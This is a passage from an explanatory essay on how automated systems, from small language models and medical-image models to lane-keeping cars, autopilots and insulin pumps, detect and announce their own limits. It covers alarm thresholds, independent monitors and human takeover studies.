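Moon then tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on the same kind of rule. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that instruction in place, the models hardly responded to the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

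One of the experiments removed the need for self-knowledge by giving the model a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct, and the threshold. The model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following the rule exactly), the average score was about 0.04. The scale is harsh, since a model that responded sensibly but gradually could score as low as 0.2, but 0.04 is still very low.

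These models are small, and the leading ones did move in the right direction, but it seems unwise to rely on a sentence in a prompt for an important stop. Ordinary code can apply the threshold to the model's probability instead, which guarantees that a stricter threshold never produces more answers. But the code can't correct a bad probability, as the trivia questions showed.

### Seeing something without reporting it

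What a model reports also depends on its task. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and showed them to four models that accept pictures. When told to describe everything, the models mentioned the star in 79% to 96% of cases, so they could clearly detect it. When told to count the ribs, the two OpenAI models never mentioned it, and the two Anthropic models mentioned it about half the time. The image set was small and included two duplicates and two pictures that weren't X-rays, but leaving those out did not change the direction of the results.

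The same thing happened with written descriptions of scans that contained both a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding. GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases when asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, and in about 100% when asked for everything significant. Among larger models, GPT-5 never mentioned it when asked about the nodule, but only a few of its answers were valid. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83% of cases, even when the instructions restricted it to the nodule.

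A model told to report only the nodule is following its instructions if it doesn't mention a collapsed lung, but a request for a detailed assessment leaves room to mention it. A designer who wants a machine to report unexpected problems may have to make that part of its task.

### Where to set the alarm

Any check on a noisy measurement involves a trade-off between misses and false alarms. If the car with lane keeping sounds its chime whenever its view of the lines gets slightly worse, it will miss few lost lanes but will also give false alarms for shadows and puddles. A less sensitive setting causes fewer false alarms but more misses, and reducing both requires better measurements.

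False alarms are a particular problem when the machine rarely reaches its limits. Suppose the machine has exceeded a limit in one of every 1,000 checks. It detects 95% of these cases, but also raises a false alarm in 2% of the other checks. In 100,000 checks, the 100 real problems produce 95 alarms and the other 99,900 checks produce 1,998, so only about 4.5% of the alarms are real. Operators who get about 21 false alarms for every real one may well start to ignore the alarms.

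By Chow's rule, such an alarm wouldn't quite justify a handover if an error is 20 times as bad as a handover, because the probability that nothing is wrong is still about 95.5%, just above the 95% threshold. But it would justify a second check if that takes little effort. If the machine stops only when two checks in a row raise an alarm, and their errors are independent, it detects 90 of the 100 real problems and raises about 40 false alarms, so 69% of its alarms are real.

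Errors in repeated checks are rarely independent. If low sun causes a camera error once, it will probably cause the same error a moment later. A second check also takes time, as Uber's one-second delay did.

Parasuraman and Hancock, in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), show that even a very good detector can give mostly false alarms when the events it detects are rare. Their example is a collision warning system for cars that detects 99.2% of impending collisions and raises a false alarm in 0.5% of other events. If one event in 1,000 is an impending collision, only one alarm in six is real, and if one event in 10,000 is, only one alarm in 50 is real.

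They suggest choosing what share of alarms should be real, then setting the threshold to achieve it. With their detector and one impending collision per 1,000 events, making four out of five alarms real requires cutting the false alarm rate to about 0.02%. The detector then misses about 7% of collisions, up from less than 1%. Whether the extra misses are worth it depends on what the driver would do with the warnings.

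### What the machine can't announce

A machine can signal a problem only if it can sense or model it. Toyoda's looms stopped when a thread broke, but they would have kept weaving with an unbroken thread of the wrong colour. The Patriot systems that misclassified friendly aircraft are a more serious example.

Measures of unfamiliarity help with limits that nobody foresaw, since a designer doesn't have to list every strange input. But they fail when the machine registers a strange input as familiar, as it did with the blacked-out lane lines in the earlier example. More sensors would catch some of these cases, and a map of the roadworks would catch that one, but each addition would miss others, so any design will leave some failures undetected. A long period without alarms may mean that the machine is working well or that it can't detect what is going wrong.

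### A second machine to check the first

Having a separate machine do the checking can reduce the number of silent failures. Self-checking is fast and takes few resources, and the machine can use internal information, such as a model's own probabilities, that an outside monitor may not have. But a fault in the machine can also affect its check. An independent monitor is useful to the extent that it fails on different occasions from the machine it checks.

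Suppose a machine's own check misses 5% of problems and a separate monitor misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 0.5%. But suppose half of the problems the self-check misses come from a dirty camera lens, and the monitor uses the same camera. The monitor then misses all of that half and a tenth of the rest, so 2.75% of problems get past both. Adding the monitor therefore cuts missed problems by less than half, instead of by 90%. If either the self-check or the monitor can stop the work, the monitor's false alarms also add to the self-check's.

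Christensen and colleagues' two-stage system for boats shows how hard full independence is to achieve. A fast monitor raises an alert when the camera view differs too much from earlier experience. A slower model that interprets images then picks a cautious manoeuvre from an approved set, or holds the boat in place until the operator takes over. On 40 harbour scenes, the slower model's choices agreed with people's judgements better than simple geometric rules did. The evidence for the fast monitor comes from a much smaller test. The slower model can interpret a burning boat in a way that ordinary collision avoidance can't, but both stages rely on the camera, so water on the lens could affect them together.

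Shin tested a monitor for the omitted scan findings. GPT-4o mini assessed the nodule and left out the life-threatening finding in all 24 cases. Shin then gave the report and the original scan description to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from another company, and instructed it to flag anything critical that was missing. It caught all 24 omissions. In 24 other cases with nothing critical to find, it raised three false alerts (about 12%).

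With so few cases, the monitor's true detection rate could be as low as 86%, and its false alert rate could be from about 3% to 32%. If only one report in 100 omitted a critical finding, a monitor with these results would raise about 124 false alerts and 10 real ones per 1,000 reports, so about 7% of its alerts would be real. That might be acceptable if a radiologist can dismiss an alert in a few seconds.

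The second model was partly independent of the first because it had different developers and a broader task, but both models read the same description of the scan. If that description had left out the collapsed lung, neither model could have reported it.

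## Do people respond better when the machine announces its limits?

If a machine can't reach a safe state alone, detecting its own limit helps only if a person then takes over well. Most experiments on this use driving simulators, because a simulated car can fail without hurting anyone. They suggest that an alert helps, though possibly more by improving what the driver does after responding than by speeding up the response.

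### The same failure with and without an alert

Alambeigi and McDonald (2023), in *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence and Scenario*, compared automation failures with and without an alert in a driving simulator, using two scenarios and two levels of urgency. Drivers took longer to take over after a silent failure, but the average difference was too small to matter much in practice. They also made more violent manoeuvres and came closer to a collision after a silent failure, and these differences were large enough to affect safety. Closeness was measured by the minimum time to collision, which is the shortest time the car ever was from hitting something if it had kept the same course and speed.

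The alert would have seemed to offer little benefit if only the drivers' response times had been measured. A plausible explanation is that drivers who get no alert spend the first moments working out what is wrong, then start to steer with less time to judge how much.

Urgency affected the drivers' performance more than the alert did. On a real road the two are hard to separate, because an early alert also makes the situation less urgent. A driver who hears a chime six seconds before a failure has six more seconds to respond than one who hears it when the failure happens.

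In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns after silent automation* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks), Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) studied how drivers manage without an alert. Thirty people travelled along a simulated motorway at 70 mph in a car that steered itself and controlled its speed. The automation switched itself off without a sound twelve times per person, each time turning the steering wheel by a barely noticeable 0.2 degrees. People had to watch the road and read out words on roadside signs during both of their drives, and on one drive they also had to find upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen.

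The drivers eventually took over after all 360 failures, but in 50 of the 356 cases with usable data (14%), the centre of the car crossed into another lane. Thirty-five of those excursions happened on the drive with the arrows. The arrows also lengthened the average takeover time from about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds. (Judging by its conclusion, the paper's text swaps these two averages.) Since nobody got an audible warning, the experiment can't show how many of the excursions one would have prevented.

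These failures were not completely silent either, because a dashboard symbol changed when the automation switched off. But in the ten seconds before a failure, people busy with the arrows directed only about 9% of their fixations at the dashboard display and the area around it, compared with 19% on the other drive, so they could easily have missed the change.

### How long do people take?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times, a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 520 average times. Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. People who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while people who had a 60-second countdown took nearly 20. The second group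 was probably in no hurry, so a long takeover time doesn't necessarily mean that a driver couldn't have acted sooner.

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across experiments, and then combined both in one statistical model. In all three analyses, people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when they had no handheld device or visual task. Requests that used sound or vibration also brought faster responses than a purely visual request or no request. Age had no consistent effect.

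The finding about sound and vibration fits the experiment with the arrows. It may even understate the value of an alert, because takeover time is measured from the request. If a car chimes four seconds before a hazard becomes visible and the driver takes control three seconds after the chime, the takeover time is three seconds, even though the driver is in control one second before the hazard becomes visible.

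Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which gives average takeover times for the four most common time budgets. A time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Subtracting the takeover time from the budget gives the time left to manoeuvre.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
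| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

The slowest responses leave the most time to spare, because people use only part of any extra warning to respond more slowly. The rows come from different experiments, so other differences between them may have played a part, but the pattern is fairly regular.

The amount of warning drivers need depends on what they were doing. Zhang and colleagues describe two other reviews. According to one, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, ten seconds is adequate. In the earlier example of the vanishing lane markings, the driver had five to six seconds in all before the car left its lane. That is probably enough for someone watching the road, but by either standard it is too short for someone reading a message.

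People can respond quickly but badly. In the experiment by Louw and colleagues, drivers took over after 1.5 seconds on bends and 2.4 seconds on straight roads, presumably because a car that stops turning on a bend visibly heads the wrong way. Yet 32 of the 50 lane excursions happened on bends, where the car left its lane sooner and needed more correction. Takeover time also only covers the period up to the driver's first push on the brake or turn of the wheel, whether or not that was the right action.

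### Steering failures of graded severity

Predicting which silent failures end badly requires knowing how much time drivers have left when they act. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured this for 28 steering failures. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, supervised a simulated car as it drove round bends at 18 mph. In every 15-second trial, the steering developed a constant error and the car began to drift towards the edge of a road three metres wide. The drivers rested their hands on the wheel and pulled a paddle behind it to take over.

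The researchers graded each failure by its time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to reach the edge of the lane if the driver did nothing. This time ranged from 2.2 seconds, when the car stopped turning and went straight, to almost 20 seconds. Four severities came up repeatedly, and the other 24 also varied in direction and timing so that drivers couldn't memorize a few failures.

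If the driver takes over after R seconds, the margin left, M, is

M = F − R

A reaction time of two seconds leaves seven seconds to spare if F is nine, and nothing if F is two. For drivers with no other task, the average margin was close to

M = 0.33 + 0.36 × F

The formula gives these values for the four repeated failures.

| Time to lane crossing (F) | Average reaction time (R) | Average margin (M) |
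|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

Each extra second of F added about a third of a second to the margin. It would have added a full second if drivers always reacted after the same delay, and nothing if they always waited until a certain margin was left. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may add up the evidence of an error over time, so that watching a small drift for a long time has the same effect as briefly seeing a large one.

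In half the trials, drivers also listened to a stream of spoken letters, pressed a button when they heard certain ones, and kept count. The task occupied their minds but left their eyes free. It reduced the average margin by about a tenth of a second and probably made their timing somewhat more variable. Drivers didn't make up for the delay by steering harder. The task weakened their first steering correction by about 12%, even when they took over with the same margin.

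Almost all the takeovers succeeded, and the car left the road in only 9 trials (0.25%). But these drivers knew a failure was coming in every trial, so the researchers used the results to predict what a wider range of drivers would do. They counted any margin under half a second as leaving the road, because by then it is usually too late to steer back.

For a failure with an F of two seconds, the model predicts that 1.3% of drivers without the letter task and 4.4% of drivers with it would leave the road. For gentler failures, with an F above four seconds, it predicts about 0.5% and 1.5%. The predicted percentages level off as failures become gentler still, but this is probably an artefact of the model's assumption that drivers' timing keeps getting more variable as F increases. The researchers themselves find that assumption implausible.

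### Why the spread matters more than the average

The letter task reduced the average margin by only a tenth of a second but roughly tripled the predicted number of cars leaving the road. Only drivers who react unusually late leave the road, and a small change in the average margin or the spread of margins can greatly increase their number.

Suppose the margin averages 1.05 seconds and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds. About 1.4% of responses then leave less than half a second. If the standard deviation doubles and the average stays the same, that share rises almost tenfold, to 13.6%. If the standard deviation stays at 0.25 seconds and the average falls by a tenth of a second, the share rises to 3.6%. So the slight average delay that Alambeigi and McDonald found after silent failures could considerably increase the share of responses that leave very little time.

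In the meta-analysis, takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. Martens and Zhang (2020), who also co-wrote the meta-analysis, point out in their talk *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. A designer who sets the warning time by the average driver is therefore designing for drivers who would have avoided a collision anyway.

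In the Leeds experiment, differences between drivers accounted for only about 35% of the variation in the margin. Around 61% came from the same driver responding sooner on some trials than on others. These shares are approximate because only 19 drivers remained in the analysis, but they suggest that keeping slow drivers out of automated cars might not solve the problem, since a driver who passes a takeover test could still be dangerously late the following week.

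Surprise adds further delay. Mole and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers respond about a second more slowly to an unpredictable takeover than to one they have some experience of. To see what this would do, they added one second to the margin a driver needs, and applied the model to cars that stop turning in the middle of a bend. On a bend of radius r, a car that goes straight on at speed v reaches the edge of its lane after about

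t = √(2rw) / v

where w is the distance from the middle of the lane to its edge. In a lane 3.65 metres wide, that gives 1.6 seconds on a country road with a 500-metre radius at 60 mph, and 2.7 seconds on a motorway with a 2,000-metre radius at 70 mph. With the extra second, the model predicts that more than 75% of such failures would end with the car out of its lane.

This calculation tests how sensitive the outcome is to delay and should not be read as a forecast. The formula also overstates the time the driver has, because it treats the car as a single point. The side of a car 1.8 metres wide would cross the line after about 1.1 seconds on the country road and 1.9 on the motorway. Few people could catch such a failure without help, however closely they were watching, so a warning would have to come before the car stopped turning.

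### A prompt to watch the road

A takeover request is a rather blunt signal when the machine cannot tell whether the driver will be needed. Someone standing beside a motorway, for example, may be about to cross or may be waiting for a tow truck. If the car requested a takeover every time it detected such a person, most of the requests would be unnecessary, with the usual drawbacks of false alarms. It could instead prompt the driver to watch while it carries on driving.

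Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested this kind of announcement in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, with 32 BMW employees in a simulator. The car drove at 120 km/h while they did a search task on a screen. Six seconds before the car reached a broken-down vehicle or roadworks, a sound and a symbol prompted them to start monitoring. In four of the six situations, nothing more happened. In the other two, a person or a piece of equipment started moving into the lane two seconds after the prompt, and the car did not react.

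The researchers excluded drivers who had spotted the situation before the prompt, which left 53 cases. In 12 of them, nearly a quarter, the driver never intervened. Drivers who only watched did nothing in 10 of 33 cases, compared with 2 of 20 for those who also had their hands on the wheel. That difference could be due to chance, and some drivers chose their own position instead of following the instructions, so it isn't strong evidence for making people hold the wheel. In a comparison group that drove without automation, everyone changed lanes.

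Some of the people who did nothing said that, much like the drivers on Volvo's test track, they had expected the car to deal with the problem. The prompt showed them where to look but did not warn them that the car would not brake.

Drivers who did respond took an average of 2.1 seconds from the moment the danger appeared, which left them about 1.9 seconds. Based on an earlier experiment, Gold and colleagues would have expected drivers to respond to a full takeover request with the same six-second budget in about 2.5 seconds, leaving 3.5 seconds. In a real emergency, the gentler prompt therefore seems to shorten the time left to act by more than 1.5 seconds. Drivers found it comfortable and useful, though not very safe, and did not want a full takeover request every time. Their assessment seems fair, since the prompt is better suited to situations that nearly always turn out to be harmless,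 provided the car can still brake in the rest.

### Continuous information about limits

Both kinds of signal arrive suddenly, but a display can keep the driver informed all the time, as Norman and others recommended for autopilots. In a master's thesis, *Human Automation Coordination*, Hopkins (2019) gave drivers in a simulator a takeover request six seconds before a failure, a display that continuously showed how reliable the automation was, or neither.

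Both the request and the display improved takeovers compared with having neither. When something outside the car suggested a failure might be coming, drivers with the reliability display seemed to take over sooner and better than those with the request. This makes sense because a driver who sees the displayed reliability fall as the road gets worse can connect the two and prepare.

But a reliability display depends on the machine's own estimate. With the blacked-out lane lines, that estimate would have stayed high all the way to the barrier. The display might then be worse than none, because it would reassure a driver who was beginning to have doubts.

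Another approach is to show drivers what the machine detects and let them compare it with the road. If the display shows no box around a pedestrian, the driver can see that the car probably hasn't detected her, even though the car can't report the miss. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested such displays with 48 drivers in a simulator. Each driver had one of four versions projected over the view ahead: boxes around detected objects, a line for the car's planned path, both, or nothing. Each driver encountered six silent failures, in which the car missed a hazard or planned to drive straight through it.

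Drivers took over in time in about 85% of cases, and the displays had no clear direct effect on whether they did. But drivers with the boxes rated their awareness of the situation higher than drivers with no display, and drivers with higher awareness were more likely to take over in time. In a statistical model linking the displays, awareness and takeover, all three displays had a significant indirect benefit. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays work by improving awareness.

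That conclusion needs some caution. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had taken over, so success may have raised the ratings as much as awareness produced success. There were also only 12 drivers for each display. Conditions outside the car had much clearer effects. Drivers took over about a second earlier when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it at first, and about 0.6 seconds earlier by day than at night. (On awareness at night the paper is inconsistent, since the results give it as lower than by day and the discussion as higher.)

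The effect on trust is more worrying. Drivers who saw the planned path rated their trust in the car about 16 points higher than those with no display, and those who saw both the path and the boxes rated it about 21 points higher. The average rating was 46. The researchers present this as an advantage, but the car was failing in all six events, sometimes with a planned path that ran straight through the hazard. The drivers who hit the obstacle on Volvo's track had all trusted their car too. Boxes alone did not clearly raise trust, and they produced higher awareness than boxes and path together, possibly because the combined display was too cluttered.

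For silent failures, showing drivers what the car detects seems more promising than showing what it intends to do, but nobody has yet shown that this clearly improves takeovers. Drivers must also notice when something is missing from the display, and people given only the highlighting did this badly in the 2025 air traffic experiment.

### Failures that the alert doesn't cover

If drivers come to rely on an alert and watch the road less, they may miss more of the failures it doesn't cover, as happened on the Royal Majesty.

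Whether this cancels out the benefit depends on how many failures the alert covers. Suppose drivers handle 95% of alerted failures. They handle 80% of silent failures if the car never gives alerts, but only 50% if they have learned to wait for one. If the alert covers a share a of all failures, drivers with alerts handle

0.95a + 0.5(1 − a)

of them. This exceeds 80% only if a is greater than two-thirds. An alert that covers half of all failures would bring the total down to about 73%, and one that covers 90% would raise it to about 91%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a good alert for too few kinds of failure can do harm.

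People can reasonably watch a machine somewhat less when it alerts them to its failures. By the earlier formula for how often to check a machine, if an alert announces nine out of ten failures that would otherwise be silent, the ideal interval between checks should be about three times as long. Cars designed to let drivers look away until a takeover request comes go much further.

There is little direct evidence on how much less people watch when the machine announces its limits. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) notes that drivers' attention tends to wane as they use partial automation over time, but this observation doesn't separate the effect of alerts from the effect of automation that usually works. The drivers in the experiments by Louw, Mole and Wang never had audible alerts, so they had no reason to wait for one. A direct test would expose two groups to the same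 silent failures after one group had spent weeks with a car that reliably announced other kinds of failure.

*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, offers the closest thing to contrary evidence. Eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, sat in the back of a car in real traffic jams and watched the road on a screen while a hidden driver at the front imitated an automated car. Although the car gave them plenty of takeover requests, the assessors kept scanning the traffic and took over without a request 43 times. But their job is to watch how people drive, the researchers had told them to monitor the system, and they had to say what they were thinking throughout. An ordinary commuter who has owned an automated car for a year has none of these reasons to stay alert.

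### From simulators to roads

Almost all the experiments in the meta-analysis used simulators, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Drivers in a simulator can't get hurt, which may make them slower to respond or more willing to see what happens. A simulator that doesn't move, like the one in Leeds, also lacks the sideways pull a driver might feel when the steering fails. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite one road study in which people responded faster than in simulators, and others in which people got faster from one ride to the next.

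But people in experiments usually know that something will fail. Drivers in the experiment by Louw and colleagues took 2.2 seconds to respond to the first failure of a type and 1.6 seconds to respond to the third, within a single afternoon. On a real road, almost every failure is the driver's first of its type. Road studies also find that after a takeover, drivers can take at least 15 seconds to look at the road ahead as much as they do in normal driving. Takeover time leaves out this period, when the driver is officially in control but may have little idea of what is in the next lane.

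Drivers on real roads probably respond faster to sound or vibration than to a dashboard symbol, as they do in simulators, because a driver who is looking elsewhere has the same difficulty noticing the symbol in both settings. The response times measured in simulators are less dependable. To decide how early a car must warn its driver, a designer needs to know how long the slowest few per cent of unsuspecting drivers take to respond on a real road. A simulator study with a few dozen volunteers who are expecting a failure is poorly suited to measuring this.

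## What goes wrong when automation halts itself?

Many problems with machine-detected stops arise because the automation halts but the process it was controlling continues. An aircraft, for example, keeps flying after its autopilot stops itself. A power loom avoids this problem because the weaving stops with it when a thread breaks, so nothing gets worse before someone repairs the thread. Other problems come from halting, or sounding an alarm, unnecessarily.

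### Alarms for nothing

An alarm is informative both when it sounds and when it stays silent. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing while it is silent.

Meyer drew this distinction in the early 2000s. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, because they give people a reason to doubt the alarm when it sounds, while misses should reduce reliance, because they give people a reason to doubt its silence. If a car chimes at shadows but has never failed to chime when drifting out of its lane, the driver should check the road when she hears the chime before she grabs the wheel. She has no extra reason to watch the lane lines while the chime is quiet.

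*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave like this. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key when the gauge left its permitted range. After some practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and half the trials contained a failure.

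One group of students had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alarms were wrong in 32 of the 80 trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect. In the results below, sensitivity measures how well students could tell a failure from a normal reading, and higher is better.

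| Alarm | Average time to respond to a failure | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 2.61 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 2.04 |

Students who heard many false alarms took more than twice as long to respond as students with no alarm, and were worse at detecting failures. They eventually agreed with 93% of the true alarms, but the delay suggests they checked the gauge first. More than half of the alarms they heard were real (40 of 72), a far higher proportion than in the earlier examples of machines that rarely reach their limits.

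As predicted, the misses reduced reliance on the alarm but left compliance intact. Students who knew that the alarm missed most failures watched the gauge themselves and responded to all but 5% of the failures it missed. When the alarm did sound, they responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm.

False alarms hurt performance more than predicted. The alarm that sounded too often never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But even during those silent periods, they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people stop trusting the alarm in general, without distinguishing between false alarms and misses. Some other experiments have found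 that misses also reduce compliance a little.

The experiment probably understates the harm that misses do when machines are reliable, so designers shouldn't always prefer misses. A failure occurred in every other trial, so students with the miss-prone alarm had every reason to do the monitoring themselves, and their response times were close to those of students with no alarm. An operator whose alarm misses one failure a year doesn't get such frequent reminders to monitor. On the Royal Majesty, the officers had come to depend on an alarm that had usually worked, and when it stayed silent they didn't notice that the ship was off course.

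False alarms can also lead operators to stop using automation altogether, or to switch off the detector meant to halt it. Parasuraman and Riley call this disuse and regard false alarms as a common cause. They think it often happens because designers set the detector's threshold without considering how rare the problem is.

Defenders of machine-detected stops can reply that an occasional false alarm does little harm compared with a silent failure. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes an experiment that supports them. Forty-nine people rode round a test track in a car they believed was driving itself, while a safety driver secretly steered it with a joystick. Some got a takeover request for no apparent reason, and others got one that the display attributed to a sensor malfunction.

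After the unexplained request, people spent about 44% of their time watching the traffic and the car's instruments, up from 35%. The explained request had a similar effect, and trust did not fall clearly more in one group than in the other. A few minutes later, the car drifted into the oncoming lane without warning. Nobody took over safely in time. Six people took over slightly late but kept the car from leaving its lane entirely, while 40 took over too late or did nothing. After a clear request, people took an average of 5.1 seconds to put their hands on the wheel, although four never tried to take over.

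One false alarm therefore seems mainly to make people somewhat less comfortable, and it may even make them watch more carefully. But the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a twentieth false alarm, and the students in Dixon's study had heard 32 by the end.

### An autopilot that let go

The autopilot on China Airlines Flight 006 masked a growing problem until the aircraft was almost out of control. On Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected as soon as its data became unreliable, but the crew still lost control.

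An Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation agency BEA, describes the following sequence of events.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Ice crystals had probably blocked the speed probes. The autopilot disconnected. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning began to sound continuously. |
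| about 2:11:35 | The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit. |
| about 2:12 | The aircraft was falling through 31,500 feet. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hit the sea. |

After the autopilot disconnected, the pilot at the controls raised the nose sharply. At one point the aircraft was climbing at 7,000 feet a minute and losing speed. In less than a minute it had left its flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes in which it could fly safely. It then stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. The pilots needed to lower the nose, but they never recognised the stall, even though the false speed readings lasted 61 seconds at most.

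The automation detected its own limits well but was much worse at handing over to the pilots. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system was "reacting as designed" when it rejected the air data and disengaged the autopilot. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but no message made this clear to the pilots. They learned that something was wrong from the disconnection warning, which surprised them.

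The automation also disconnected only partly. The flight directors, crossbars on the display that suggest how far to raise or lower the nose, stayed connected but disappeared and came back several times. Just before the stall warning began to sound continuously, they reappeared with a target of climbing at 1,400 feet a minute, and the BEA thinks the pilot may have followed them. Meanwhile, the flight controls had switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, and he may not have understood what that meant.

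The pilots had reasons to doubt the stall warning both when it sounded and when it was silent. Brief warnings just after the disconnection may have seemed spurious. The warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. They may not have heard it at all, because they were under great strain and another alarm was also sounding. Later, the warning kept stopping and starting while the aircraft was still stalled. The computers treated the readings it needed as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so even a crew that trusted the warning could have mistaken the silence for the end of the stall.

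*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways for human oversight to be effective. The least demanding is taking over when a system reaches the limit of its competence. The others are spotting its errors and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. The paper adds that a safe transfer requires the person to understand the situation. That requirement made taking over very hard on Flight 447, where neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings at that altitude.

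The pilots made serious mistakes, but the BEA doesn't treat them as peculiar to this crew. Crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply the same procedure, and many had doubted the stall warning. The BEA criticises a safety model that assumes pilots will first steady the aircraft and then quickly identify the right procedure. Pilots who are too surprised to steady the aircraft may never get as far as identifying the procedure.

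Without reliable speeds, it seems right that the autopilot didn't carry on as normal, because it might have pushed the aircraft into a stall itself and given the pilots even less warning. But automation can reject bad data without giving up control in the same second. The procedure for pilots was to set a suitable nose angle and engine thrust until the problem was clear. The aircraft measured its nose angle with other sensors, so the automation could in principle have held both steady for a minute while it alerted the pilots to what had failed. A fixed setting has its own risks in turbulence, and the idea is much easier to suggest in hindsight.

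### A pump that keeps asking for help

Automation can also return small tasks to the user so often that using it becomes a job. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to supply it day and night. Too much makes their blood glucose dangerously low, and too little lets it rise. A hybrid closed-loop system measures glucose with a sensor under the skin and adjusts the background dose from an insulin pump, but the user still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

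The first such system on the market was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G. *Current Diabetes Technology* reports that its automatic mode adjusted the dose every five minutes. To use that mode, people had to prick a finger and enter a blood glucose reading every 12 hours, and again whenever the pump prompted them. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* puts the total at two to four readings a day, or about 700 to 1,500 a year.

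These requests make sense because the sensor is imperfect, and a pump that acts on a wrong reading may deliver a harmful dose. But they require the user to make up for the sensor's weakness, and the user may be asleep or driving. A user who doesn't provide the reading loses automatic mode and has to manage the dose as with an ordinary pump.

Losing automatic mode matters because the mode helps control glucose. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a three-month trial in which adults' time in their target glucose range rose from 69% to 74%, or about 1.2 more hours a day, and adolescents' rose from 60% to 67%. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attention participants received. The averages also don't show how often the pump left automatic mode or how many people later stopped using it. The number of finger pricks shows that the system was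 demanding, but not how many users found it too demanding.

Medtronic's later MiniMed 780G also gives correction doses automatically when glucose is too high. The FLAIR trial compared the two systems in adolescents and young adults. With the newer system, participants spent more time in the target range, got fewer alerts, and spent a similar amount of time with low glucose.

This suggests that safety doesn't require frequent interruptions. If people can have fewer alerts without spending more time at low glucose, the older system was probably interrupting them more than it needed to. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the alerts, because the newer system also calculated doses differently. Better dosing may have kept glucose away from the levels that set off alerts.

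### When every car asks at once

A pump's request for help interrupts one person. Robotaxis share a limited number of remote staff, so the burden of each request also depends on how many other cars need help at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests spiked, and some cars waited for an answer on already congested streets.

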